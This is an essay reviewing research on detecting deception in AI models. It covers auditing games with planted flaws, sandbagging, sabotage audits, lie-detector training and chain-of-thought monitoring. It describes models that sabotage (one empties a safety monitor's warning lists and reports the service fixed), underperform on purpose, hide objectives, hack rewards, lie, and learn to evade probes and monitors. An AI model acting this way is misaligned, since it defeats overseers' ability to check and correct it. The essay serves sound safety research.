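In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) call the lack of good examples the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to mislead someone for a purpose, so applying the label means making a claim about what the model believed and wanted.

Such claims are easier to support for animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and can work out what it believes from what it does. Researchers know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so they have to guess at its goals and beliefs together. In a plain conversation, the model's words are its only actions, so if it contradicts itself, researchers have no other behavior to help them tell which statement it believed.

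Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animal deception. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and would play differently against someone else. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically. Some cases are hard to place, such as a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may understand what its owner will conclude, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The second explanation seems more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical.

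The engineer in the billing example could try the same kind of check by telling the agent, before it reports, that she will run the forty tests herself. If it still claims that all forty pass, the claim is probably a habit. If it admits the fault only when she says she will run them, it may be keeping track of what she will believe, although training could also have taught it to respond to the mention of a check.

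Real experiments contain the same ambiguity. In one, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to grant the loans. The scoring favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It could have been planning to conceal the information or have picked up a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but say someone would have to investigate to find out.

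Role-play causes a different problem. Models are usually reluctant to lie, so researchers often put them in a story that encourages it. One prompt in MASK, a set of such prompts that xAI uses in its risk management framework, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. If it was playing a part, it wasn't deceiving anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real products.

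A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, it claimed to be Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a lie detector would be right not to flag it. A researcher who had labelled the statement a lie would count this as a miss.

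### Ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They find all of them useful and none sufficient.

Researchers could look for statements that the model believes are false, rather than for deception. Examples of such statements are much easier to produce, and a good detector of them would catch any strategic deception that involves lying. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether something it says while playing a character counts as a falsehood.

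Researchers could label behaviour as deceptive when the model's chain of thought says that it intends to mislead the user. Those labels would hardly be in doubt, but deception that the model never wrote down would be labelled honest. The test would therefore be least informative about models that deceive without writing it down, which are the models overseers most need it for.

Researchers could train a false belief or a habit of lying into a model, so that they know what the tools should find. Smith and colleagues were initially hopeful about this approach, but they now think that checking whether the training produced a real belief is about as hard as checking any other belief. If researchers also train the model not to admit the belief, they lose the easiest way of checking.

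Researchers could study deception "in the wild", for instance among coding agents that cheat on their tasks. If an agent rewrites a test and then reports that the software works, its actions contradict its words, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements. However, real cases have many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

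Finally, researchers could test detectors on simple cases and hope that the results carry over. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can currently check whether this has worked, though they don't claim that it will fail. They add that a developer would want evidence before delaying a release because of a detector's result. The results will carry over only if different acts of deception have something in common inside the model, and they may not. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without any component that represents them, because its search for good moves finds each one separately.

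They still think that strategic deception is identifiable in principle and that the difficulties can be overcome. They object to the examples available today.

### Auditing games

Auditing games avoid part of the labelling problem, because whoever planted the flaw knows what it is. Olah's team at OpenAI was using them by 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a version in which one researcher modifies an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Olah hoped that tools that reliably reveal such changes would also catch real alignment problems.

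In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then to keep this objective secret. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. This is a good result for the auditors, but all four teams examined the same model, so it is weak evidence of how many other flaws they would have found.

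People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gets round this by having AI agents play it many times from the same starting point. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents running in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents' successes depended on two tools, interpretability and a search through the model's training data. In one run, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and its answer included packing bottled water.

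A different Anthropic agent held hundreds of probing conversations with models that had ten planted behaviours between them. It uncovered seven by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. Researchers told a third agent what behaviour to look for, and it built tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but checking a specific suspicion seems to be much easier than coming up with one.

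### Saboteurs that made no effort to hide

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor searched for and reported that the service was fixed.

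An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of the five models, and a researcher then had two hours to judge whether each model was working against the company. He was right about all five, putting the probability above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three. It correctly flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. His comparison was also unusually difficult because the two harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say the scores alone would have exposed all three sabotaging models if he had compared them with a released model.

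Nobody had trained these saboteurs to avoid detection, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The audit therefore suggests that Anthropic would notice a model that was openly working against it, but leaves open whether it would notice one that took care to hide it.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is the largest collection of models with known flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in particular situations, such as a slight preference for Russian interests in discussions of policy. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the copies not to confess, using a milder and a stronger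 version of that training. The collection has 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, method and level of training against confession.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was examining, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right.

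| What the investigator could use | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus sampling of user messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilled replies with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

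The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply. These tools were better than ordinary chat only when the helper model generated many varied inputs for the investigator.

Tools that read or change the model's internal activity did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and only mildly trained not to confess. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and mildly trained not to confess, and they lowered the rate by three or four percentage points on models more strongly trained not to confess. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they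 didn't have, which the investigator then looked for.

The weak results were partly due to the investigator agent. When it examined a model that secretly wrote programs to pass specific tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was close to the answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". They expect a better agent to use the same evidence more effectively, so the figures understate what internal tools could do with such an agent.

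The figures also overstate how useful every tool is. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so false alarms in the usual sense are impossible, and the benchmark does not penalise the investigator for nine wrong guesses out of ten. An overseer given ten accusations against a model, with a 58% chance that one of them was true, would still have to do most of the work of finding out which, if any, was correct.

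### A game that the auditors lost

AISI did count false alarms in its game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) in some tests. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of about the same size had to identify the sandbagging models.

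The blue team had done fairly well in a practice game with simpler models. It caught one of two sandbaggers, had some suspicion of the other, and accused none of the three harmless models. In the final game it had 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger called Oak. It accused all three harmless models and cleared the other sandbagger, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

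The team relied mainly on black-box methods. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a genuinely weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in what it wrote. The team also tried many different prompts, expecting a sandbagger's scores to jump, but prompts that had nothing to do with the task often raised the scores of harmless models too. One of the accused, Yew, was a small honest model with layers added that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team had that same small model on hand as a trusted reference. It expected more from Yew because of its apparent size and put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. (The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to overstate its confidence.)

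Probes for deception did better. They gave clearly raised scores on Cedar across many of the tests, and on no other model. But double negatives also triggered them, and the team wasn't convinced that they were measuring deception, so it gave them little weight. Smith and colleagues warn of this situation, in which a detector works but is of little use because people have no grounds for trusting it.

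For the second phase, the team got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much its scores rose. Cedar's scores rose a great deal, and the team correctly flagged it. The team also cleared one of the harmless models, but it ran out of time to try the method on the tests where Oak was underperforming and withdrew its correct accusation against Oak. The final score was two out of five.

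| | Sandbaggers caught | Harmless models accused |
|---|---|---|
| Practice game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Later analysis showed that one worked example would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. The method restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to remove sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

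Black-box tools performed best in AuditBench, probes were the better tool in the first phase of AISI's game, and interpretability was important in Anthropic's. A likely reason for the difference is that many of the AuditBench behaviours are visible to anyone who asks the right question, whereas Cedar's answers looked like those of an honest, weaker model. If so, reading a model's internals is most useful where its outputs reveal nothing, as optimists about interpretability have always claimed, though one model is not much evidence for this.

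### How well planted flaws stand in for natural ones

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small and readable part of it, while a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training could spread much more widely through it. AISI's sandbagging models underperformed unless their input contained a particular signal, and Taylor and colleagues caution that the abilities of such models may be easier to elicit than those of a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

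These tests may also be too hard. AISI's red team trained the models to underperform directly, so they never had to reason about when to hold back. This ruled out catching them through their chain of thought, and may have left them without any clear internal representation of what they were doing. A model that decided on its own to fail a test would have a motive, and perhaps a plan, that a tool could find. But it might also notice the investigation and adapt. AISI's sandbaggers are probably closer to an opossum playing dead by reflex than to a poker player bluffing, so a tool built to detect deliberate deception could be correct not to flag them.

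AuditBench offers some evidence on how much the origin of a flaw matters, because it includes models trained in four different ways to have the same 14 behaviours. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given mild training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given stronger training against confession. The behaviours were the same, so the change in training cut the success rate by more than half. Natural flaws arise in yet another way, and nobody knows how the success rate on them would compare with these figures. Sheshadri and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that researchers should test each tool on models trained in many different ways.

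### How many tests would be enough

Suppose that these doubts went away and researchers had models that really were deceptive. They would still need a great many of them. If a tool misses a share m of deceptive models, the chance that it catches all of n independent test models is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3/n when n is large

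| Deceptive models tested, with no misses | Miss rate that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Anthropic's auditor caught all three saboteur models in its tests, but that result is compatible with missing well over half of all such models. Thirty tests without a miss would still be compatible with a miss rate near 10%. To support a catch rate of 99.9%, a tool would need about 3,000 tests without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss.

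There are about 130 test models in all, counting those in AuditBench, a second set of 56 that its makers built on a smaller Chinese model, and the flawed models in the AISI and Anthropic games. A tool that caught every one of them, which none has come close to doing, could still have a miss rate of 2.3%. That calculation is generous, because it treats the models as independent when most are variations on the same 14 behaviours. Running an agent 16 times on each model, as AuditBench does, gives a more precise figure for that model but adds no new flaws.

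These tests therefore can't show that the tools meet Nanda's rough standard for high reliability, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, even if they do. This supports his view that interpretability won't provide such assurance soon. But pessimists can't conclude from AISI's game that the tools are poor in general, because catching one sandbagger out of two is compatible with almost any catch rate between 1% and 99%. The game does show that a determined red team can beat a competent blue team.

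An optimist can answer that the standard applies to all the safeguards together. Someone who thinks that only 1% of models are deceptive needs a tool that catches 90% of them to lower the chance of releasing one to about 0.1%, and 30 tests without a miss would nearly support that rate. Someone who thinks the share is 50% needs a tool that catches 99.8%, and about 1,500 such tests.

Combining tools helps less with the testing than it seems to. If three tools each passed thirty tests without a miss, that would roughly support a 90% catch rate for each. But a combined rate of 99.9% also assumes that their misses are independent, which those tests wouldn't show. To test the combined rate directly, researchers would again need about 3,000 models. In AISI's game, the odd habits that the red team planted misled both the people reading transcripts and the probes, which gives some reason to doubt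 that misses are independent.

Test models are at least getting easier to make. AuditBench produced its models with largely automated methods and published them, and AI agents can now do the auditing. A few dozen models, rather than 3,000, are enough to show that one tool is much better than another, or that a popular tool does harm, as with steering towards honesty.

AISI's rules forbade the red team from training its models against tools that read their internal activity, because earlier research had shown that such training can defeat these tools. The results for probes therefore don't cover models trained to evade them, and testing more models built under the same rules would not fill that gap.

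## Using transparency during training

A developer can use transparency tools while a model is still being trained, and stop the run if she sees something worrying. She can also make the model's reward depend on a tool's output, so that training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. This might make the model honest, or it might only teach the model to look honest.

### Barnett's argument about finished models

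In 2019, Matthew Barnett described how a deceptive model could get past an overseer as intelligent as itself. A transparency tool T turns a model m into a description, such as a chart, a paragraph or some simplified code. The overseer O can't make sense of the weights directly, so it judges the description:

verdict = O(T(m))

The tool has to balance brevity against faithfulness, because a complete description would be as hard to read as the model and a short one leaves things out. Barnett imagined an advanced image classifier that recognises cars and has a separate branch for dark scenes. The branch looks like sensible engineering, but suppose the model has worked out that people will use it at night, and it stops behaving well when a scene is dark. The tool omits the branch as a minor detail, and the overseer approves the model.

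A deceiver therefore only has to beat the tool or the overseer, whichever is weaker. A cleverer overseer doesn't help if the tool has already left out the evidence. A much stronger tool would help, but if it could recognise every branch that matters, it could reach the verdict without the overseer. Barnett suspected it would be better to train a single deception checker directly on models.

He drew an analogy with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. If someone tried to help the second network by giving it a report on odd shadows and bad lighting instead of the picture, the first network would only have to get the shadows and lighting right. Giving the second network both the picture and the report would mean it had more to process, and it could have learned to notice shadows without the report.

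Barnett conceded that nobody can train a human overseer in this way, which he called the biggest weakness of his argument, though not a fatal one. Another participant asked what examples the checker would learn from, and why it would generalise to real deceivers. This objection is more serious because a picture checker learns from an endless supply of correctly labelled fakes and real photographs, and nobody has a comparable supply of deceptive models.

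### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger agreed that there is little hope of catching a model that is already trying to defeat transparency tools. He thought developers should instead use the tools during training to prevent such a model from developing. This is the reasoning behind precursor checking, which lets developers intervene while the model still has no reason to hide anything.

Barnett replied that an overseer can probably catch a deceptive model after training, unless the model is much smarter than the overseer. He accepted that watching the model throughout training could make the guarantee much stronger.

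Hubinger had already set out a detailed proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, building on an idea of Paul Christiano's. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the developers penalise the misbehaviour. But some inputs are impossible to construct. For example, RSA-2048 is a very large number made by multiplying two primes, which nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees those primes. It could check them by multiplying, but an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to find them, which is far harder.

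Christiano's relaxation is to let the adversary describe the situation without producing it. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is enough. The overseer then estimates what the model would do, and in Hubinger's version the penalty is roughly

P(the situation arises in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given the situation)

for the worst description the adversary can find. If the model had a 2% chance of meeting the factors and a 50% chance of misbehaving when it did, the penalty would be 0.01. (These figures are invented.)

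Nobody can measure the second probability by running the model, so the overseer has to estimate it by looking inside. Hubinger says transparency tools might have to reveal what the model knows about the world, what most influences its decisions, how it would act in situations nobody can stage, and what goal it is pursuing, if any. He gives the approach little chance without this transparency. He thinks the hardest condition to meet is that training can find a model that performs well and whose good behaviour the overseer can verify. An overseer that distrusts whatever it can't read will reject harmless opaque models along with harmful ones.

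The same essay includes a calculation that shows how little good behaviour in training proves without a look inside. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in n training episodes and then runs for m episodes in use. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is

m / (n + m + 1)

With a million episodes each of training and use, the chance is about one half. A popular model runs far more often in use than in training, so the chance approaches certainty. This estimate assumes that the model can't tell training from use, but a deceptive model would try to.

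To oversee training as it happens, Hubinger suggests something like the following:

1. The developers save copies of the model as it trains.
2. At intervals, people working with an earlier version that they trust inspect the current one.
3. If they find a fault, they search back through the saved copies for the point where it appeared, halving the range each time. Ten inspections are enough to search about a thousand copies.
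4. They retrain from just before that point, with a change that prevents the fault.

This fails if the model can go from harmless to able to fool the inspectors between two inspections. Olah's team was working on a technique that might help, called model diffing. It compares two models and describes how their concepts differ. In the billing example, the engineer could check what had changed since last week's version instead of having to understand the whole agent.

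### Whether deceit develops gradually

Hubinger's reply depends on deception developing slowly and leaving visible signs on the way. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so a model's first attempts at deception might well be clumsy. But small changes in weights can produce sudden changes in ability, as when language models abruptly learn to continue repeated patterns.

A model could also become deceptive without any change to its weights. Hubinger considers a model that is non-deceptive only because it hasn't thought hard enough about its situation. With more time or information, it might work out that deceiving people would serve its goals. It could then pass every inspection for deception during training and become deceptive after release. To catch this beforehand, inspectors would have to recognise the goals that made the deception possible.

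Some evidence suggests that misalignment can give an early warning. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on tasks with exploitable scoring. The models learned to cheat and also developed unintended goals or strategies that nobody had directly rewarded. Cheating is comparatively easy to observe, so developers who took it seriously could have intervened. The study doesn't establish that visible cheating always comes before other forms of misalignment.

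Developers have begun to examine more of the training process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability both during training and before release, and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout. In November 2026, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. The team will receive selected training checkpoints and assess, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting oversight. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs.

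### Rewarding a clean verdict

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a more ambitious use of transparency than inspection, which alone doesn't change a model. People give feedback during training on how the model reached its answer as well as on the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Grading outputs alone may never correct a fault in the model's reasoning, because the fault may hardly show in its outputs during training.

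Suppose the engineer attaches a lie-detecting probe to the billing agent and takes away its reward whenever the probe fires. Unless the probe is robust to training, the agent may learn to make false reports that the probe doesn't detect instead of learning to stop making them. Both changes avoid the penalty, and if the agent is still rewarded for jobs it falsely reports as finished, undetected lying gets the most reward.

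In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Olah and his co-authors had seen the danger earlier. In the passage where they recommended feedback on a model's decision-making, they also warned that a model might end up "fooling us".

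Yudkowsky's statement doesn't specify how much of each a developer will get. That depends on how good the detector is, how easily training can find ways to evade it, and how much evasion increases reward.

### Penalising suspicious thoughts

The best-known warning from an experiment comes from the other half of the 2025 study by Baker and colleagues. After finding that a monitor could catch a model exploiting flaws in its grading by reading the model's chain of thought, they used such a monitor in reinforcement learning to penalise chains of thought that revealed a plan to exploit the grading. They used independent information about whether the model really cheated only for evaluation.

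Cundy and Gleave (2025) recount in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the written reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. This result has become known as obfuscated reward hacking, in which a model still exploits the grading but its reasoning no longer reveals the plan. A billing agent trained this way might stop writing that changing the fortieth test would be quicker, but still change it. Penalizing the reasoning also makes it worse evidence, because the model then has the same incentive to clean up its reasoning as its outputs.

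### An experiment with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, tried a less direct approach. They used a lie detector to help label the training data, but did not attach it to the reward. Developers have an economic reason to do this, because careful human review is expensive and a detector can pick out the answers that need it. Cundy and Gleave therefore wanted to know when it would produce honest models.

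They built a set of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background information for an AI assistant, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%.

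The experiment had four stages:

1. The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples, using the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.
2. They ran the probe on the remaining answers and scored each one, giving 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. This imitates cheap labellers who like a pleasing lie and careful ones who review whatever the probe flags.
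3. They turned the scores into preferences. An answer scoring a beats one scoring b with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie does so about 12% of the time.
4. They trained the model on these preferences and checked how often it lied, using GPT-4o as a judge. The judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

They compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a separate reward model scores them, and training reinforces the higher-scoring ones. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of answers that other models wrote, so the model has much less opportunity to discover what gets rewarded.

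| Training method | Probe's catch rate when labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying increased abruptly once the probe's catch rate fell below about 75%. The model then lied in more than 85% of its answers, and almost all of these lies evaded the probe used in its training. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

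The result also depended on how far the model could move from its starting point. In GRPO, the training software maximises

reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the distance is a standard statistical measure called KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the leash. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a weak leash led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while strengthening it brought the rate of lying towards zero. When the probe caught about 90%, the leash mattered much less.

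Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, choosing training methods with little exploration, keeping the trained model close to an honest one, and having a separate monitor that plays no part in training. This advice improves on a blanket warning never to train with a detector, but their explanation of the good results is less comforting. Undetected lying always had the highest expected score. With a very sensitive probe, the data contained so few successful lies that the reward model apparently didn't learn to score them highly. When the researchers substituted a reward model trained on the true scores, GRPO generally produced more deception at the same catch rate. The honest models were therefore honest partly because training had failed to find the highest-scoring strategy, which a more capable system might find.

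The evasion was incomplete, however. Many of the undetected lies still scored higher on the probe than truthful answers did, but not high enough to cross the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

The probe always read the original model's activations, even when evaluating text from the trained model, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote. The results don't show what happens when training can also change the activations that a probe reads.

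### The same method on larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, repeated the experiment in 2026 on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They also kept the trained models at a similar distance from their reference models, so that differences in how strongly training constrained the models wouldn't distort the comparison.

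With a probe that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust only at catch rates of 80% or more. At catch rates of 80% or less, larger reward models were better at identifying undetected lies and giving them high scores, which worked against this trend. But larger models were also less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and a constraint on training kept them near that starting point.

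An assistant that tells an undetected lie in 14% of its answers is hardly trustworthy. But the setting was deliberately harsh, because the simulated labellers preferred lies. The researchers also used a fixed threshold to decide which lies counted as undetected. It was stricter than the one a very sensitive probe would use, so such a probe might have caught some of those lies. The direction of the trend is more informative than the 14% figure, and it favours optimists, at least for this kind of training, but the trend rests on very few runs of the largest model.

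False alarms were a bigger practical problem. A probe trained on a different set of lies still limited deception fairly well, but on Qwen models it flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. In another test, the probe was trained on other models' answers, while the model's training data came from the model itself. When set to catch a high share of lies, that probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

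They also tried a cheaper version in which nobody reviews the flagged answers and every flag counts as a lie. At high catch rates, this worked about as well as the original, and it didn't increase deception even in a test where the probe wrongly flagged up to about half of the truthful answers. But the researchers didn't measure how the training affected the models' other abilities. Penalising half of a model's honest answers might produce a model that rarely lies but is much less useful.

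Both lie-detector studies leave out conditions that matter for current AI agents. They cover only lies that contradict something in the conversation, and neither tests reasoning models. Training on preferences is also becoming a smaller part of how developers improve models, as they rely more on tasks whose results software can check.

### Could detectors produce honest models?

FAR.AI is optimistic in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. If a lie detector keeps working when models are trained against it, developers could use it to make models honest as well as to catch dishonest ones. Aligning a model would then become an ordinary engineering problem, in which developers find a failure, change the training and check again.

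The organisation gives two reasons to think that hiding from a probe on a model's activations is harder than hiding from a monitor that reads its text. First, a model that deceives strategically has to keep internal representations of the truth and of what it is concealing. It also uses these representations for other work, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable, and it can't easily learn new ones late in training. Second, ordinary training puts less pressure on a model's internals than on its outputs.

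The second reason becomes much weaker once developers reward a model according to what a probe finds, because this applies exactly that pressure. The first reason is stronger, but a model may be able to evade a simple probe by changing only the part of its representation of the truth that the probe reads, without abandoning the rest.

Experiments that tested this more directly had mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite two studies. In the first, from 2025, Gupta and Jenner found that models can learn to evade monitors of their internal activity when training directly rewards them for keeping a behaviour while lowering the monitor's score. In the second, from 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues used deception probes in reinforcement learning. Models could learn to obfuscate there too, but a strong enough limit on how far training could move the model from its original behaviour, or a suitable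 weight on the probe's penalty, prevented it. FAR.AI describes its own recent work as showing a "surprising lack of optimization against probes".

These findings are compatible, because Gupta and Jenner trained models specifically to evade probes, while ordinary reinforcement learning would find evasion only by chance. Their result shows that models can evade a probe, and the other findings suggest that evasion isn't inevitable. It is still unclear how hard a developer can train a model before evasion appears. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong penalties for moving away from the original model are practical for the most advanced reasoning models, whose developers use weaker and weaker ones. FAR.AI also says that the research does not yet support using lie detectors to develop aligned models.

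### When the trade is worth making

Training on a detector can reduce deception and damage the detector at the same time. Take 1,000 candidate models of which 100 are deceptive, with a detector that wrongly flags 5% of the others. As before, if it catches 90% of the deceptive ones, about 1.2% of the models that pass are deceptive. Here are some of the things that training on the detector might do:

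| Effect of training on the detector | Deceptive models | Catch rate | Models flagged | Deceptive share of models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 100 | 90% | 135 | 1.2% |
| Weakens the detector only | 100 | 50% | 95 | 5.5% |
| Weakens the detector and reduces deception | 20 | 50% | 59 | 1.1% |
| Reduces deception only | 20 | 90% | 67 | 0.2% |

In the third row, the two effects almost exactly cancel. The detector misses five times the share of deceptive models it did before, but there are only a fifth as many. Roughly, the trade is worthwhile if training reduces the number of deceptive models by a larger factor than it raises the miss rate.

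The developer can't tell from the number of alarms which row applies. If training had made every model honest, the detector would flag 50 of them by mistake. If training had left all 100 deceptive models deceptive but cut the catch rate to 5%, the detector would also flag 50, made up of 5 deceptive models and 45 honest ones. In the first case, none of the models that pass are deceptive, and in the second, 10% are.

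This is why Cundy and Gleave want a separate monitor that is not used in training. If it still caught 90% of deceptive models, it would flag 135 models in the bad case and 50 in the good one. But if the models had learned a general way of looking honest, the separate monitor might miss them too. The developer can also use this monitor only a limited number of times, because if she keeps adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging models, she is training on it as well.

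The table assumes that training never increases deception. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, GRPO with a weak probe made lying the model's normal behaviour, because the labellers rewarded every lie the probe missed. A developer who uses a poor detector and leaves the incentive to lie in place could end up with more deceptive models and a worse way of finding them.

### Keeping the graders from seeing the reasoning

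On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises. Under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. A monitor can still read the chain of thought and raise an alarm, but its findings don't affect the score used in training.

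Companies have found this rule hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic took a long time to notice it. An earlier error had exposed far fewer episodes during the training of Opus 4.6.

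OpenAI made a similar mistake. It built a system to detect when graders had seen the chain of thought, scanned its past training runs, and found that this had happened in some of them, including in 1.5% of episodes in the affected part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. It concluded that the damage was probably slight. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same monitorability score.

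OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, to comment on its analysis before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with it. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident itself had raised, and illustrates the remaining concern with a hypothetical case. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalised it only in those episodes. Over a long training run, the model could learn to leave such thoughts out, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score would look the same.

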